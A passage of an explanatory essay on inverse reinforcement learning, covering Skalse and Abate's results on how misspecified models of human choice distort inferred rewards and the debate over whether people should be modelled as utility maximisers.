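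They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People regularly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Another approach is to use tasks with known rewards to learn how people choose, then apply the result to tasks with unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

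### Small modelling errors and large reward errors

Any model of how people choose will be wrong in some details. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much these errors can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite.

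Their first result covers models in which a small change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, including the common models of noisy choice. In any such model, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to an error of almost 1 in the inferred reward. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 chooses the better of two options 50.5% of the time because its reward is 0.02 higher. An observer who records 49.5% infers the opposite preference. The distance is then 1, although acting on the wrong preference loses only 0.02 in reward in this choice. The measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it can exaggerate the harm, but the same error can lose much more reward in a new environment, as earlier examples showed.

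Skalse and Abate also prove that standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the learner has the discount factor even slightly wrong. (They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between the standardised rewards is 60 degrees.) Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the true one is 0.90. It can add the earlier trivial reward, φ(s) − 0.91φ(s′) for moving from s to s′, without affecting the fit. Let φ be 0 in the warm room and −1,000 in the cold one. With the true discount factor, the added term no longer cancels, and each move that ends in the cold room earns an extra 10. A machine using this reward would go to the cold room even if the rest of the reward favoured warmth by 1 per step.

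Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. If the learner thinks an action leads to two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 100 for reaching one and −100 for reaching the other cancel out. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the action gains 2 on average. Observing other environments with different probabilities helps to rule out these rewards, because the rewards affect behaviour there. It doesn't rule out the term built from φ, which the learner expects to cancel in those environments too.

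These are worst cases, and both examples involve large rewards that happen to cancel. A learner that favoured small rewards would avoid these cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards may help, but the observer then has to make sure the restricted class still contains the true reward.

Misjudging how random the expert is does less damage, since it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) summarises an earlier analysis, which found that assuming perfect optimality is highly sensitive to error, while assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate errors. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show that Boltzmann rationality tolerates only errors about the amount of randomness if the whole ranking of policies has to be right.

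The same paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human choice can produce large errors in the reward, but better models reduce them. Improving an imperfect model can therefore be worthwhile, even though the theorems don't guarantee that a nearly correct one is good enough.

### Why passing is not proof

A person can pass the test without revealing much about their values. Two of Lazzati and Metelli's participants fell short by at most 1% under all four utility functions in the earlier comparison, from the risk-averse square root to the risk-seeking square. Both passed, but their choices revealed almost nothing about their attitudes to risk. Testing people in several similar environments would have the same weakness as testing them in one, and almost anyone can pass if the class of utility functions is permissive.

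A bias that affects every environment in the same way is harder to detect. Suppose a driver believes motorway accidents are ten times as likely as they really are. The expected harm from an accident is its probability multiplied by how bad it is, so the driver behaves exactly like someone with correct beliefs who considers a motorway accident ten times as bad. One utility function explains the driver's routes in every city, so adding more cities won't expose the error. A navigation system that learned this function would keep avoiding motorways even if the driver would prefer to use them after learning the true risk.

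Giving the driver accurate information would distinguish the two explanations. The driver should then start using motorways if the cause was a false belief, but not if it was a greater fear of such accidents. For this purpose, changing what the person knows is more informative than changing the roads.

Predicting behaviour after a real change in circumstances is better evidence for a utility model than fitting past behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Todd and Wolpin of a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin estimated a utility model from families who received no payments, and it accurately predicted how the payments changed the behaviour of families who received them. This result supports using the model to design similar policies. It doesn't show that the families made no shared mistakes, because a model that includes those mistakes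 could predict just as well.

### Should we model people as approximate utility maximisers?

The main argument for doing so is that it often works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the approach but agree that it has been extremely successful in economics and has influenced many other fields. It can also predict individual behaviour. When Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing.

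Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people depart from this model systematically and that many everyday problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally. They favour *resource-rational* models, in which people make good use of limited time and computing power. A defender of the utility function can accept this and keep it, since a resource-rational person also has goals. But the observer must then also know the person's mental limits, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to be extremely difficult in practice.

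A deeper objection is that people may have no complete ranking to discover. Suppose someone chooses to become a lawyer rather than a musician, but chooses music when law comes with an extra £1,000. If utility rises with money, no utility function explains both choices, because law would have to be at least as good as music, and music at least as good as law with the bonus. Yet the person need not have made a mistake. The two careers may be what philosophers call *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either.

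A defender could answer that the person is almost indifferent and chooses with some randomness. The observer can test this by raising the bonus. If the person still sometimes picks one career and sometimes the other at £5,000, but never turns down £5,000 when two jobs are otherwise the same, small random errors don't explain the choices well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest describing such a person with several utilities or a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. These descriptions fit more behaviour but predict less, since they don't specify what the person will choose when two options are unranked.

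They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or fairness, so the same person may rank the same options differently in another context. A defender of the single utility function can include the context in the description of the outcomes, but each addition makes the test easier to pass and leaves the learner with less that applies to new situations.

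Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of matching preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. This avoids the need to find one utility function behind everything a person does. A defender of preference matching can reply that people would still have to say how an assistant should weigh honesty against tact, for example, and that their answers may be as inconsistent as their choices. Critics can answer that people can discuss and revise an explicit standard, whereas a utility function inferred from behaviour may contain mistakes that the people observed never endorsed.

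The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards where people are willing to weigh their values against each other on a single scale, as travellers may with time, distance and scenery. They reject it for general-purpose assistants, whose decisions cover many parts of a person's life. Those assistants would also rely most on one utility function in situations nobody has demonstrated.
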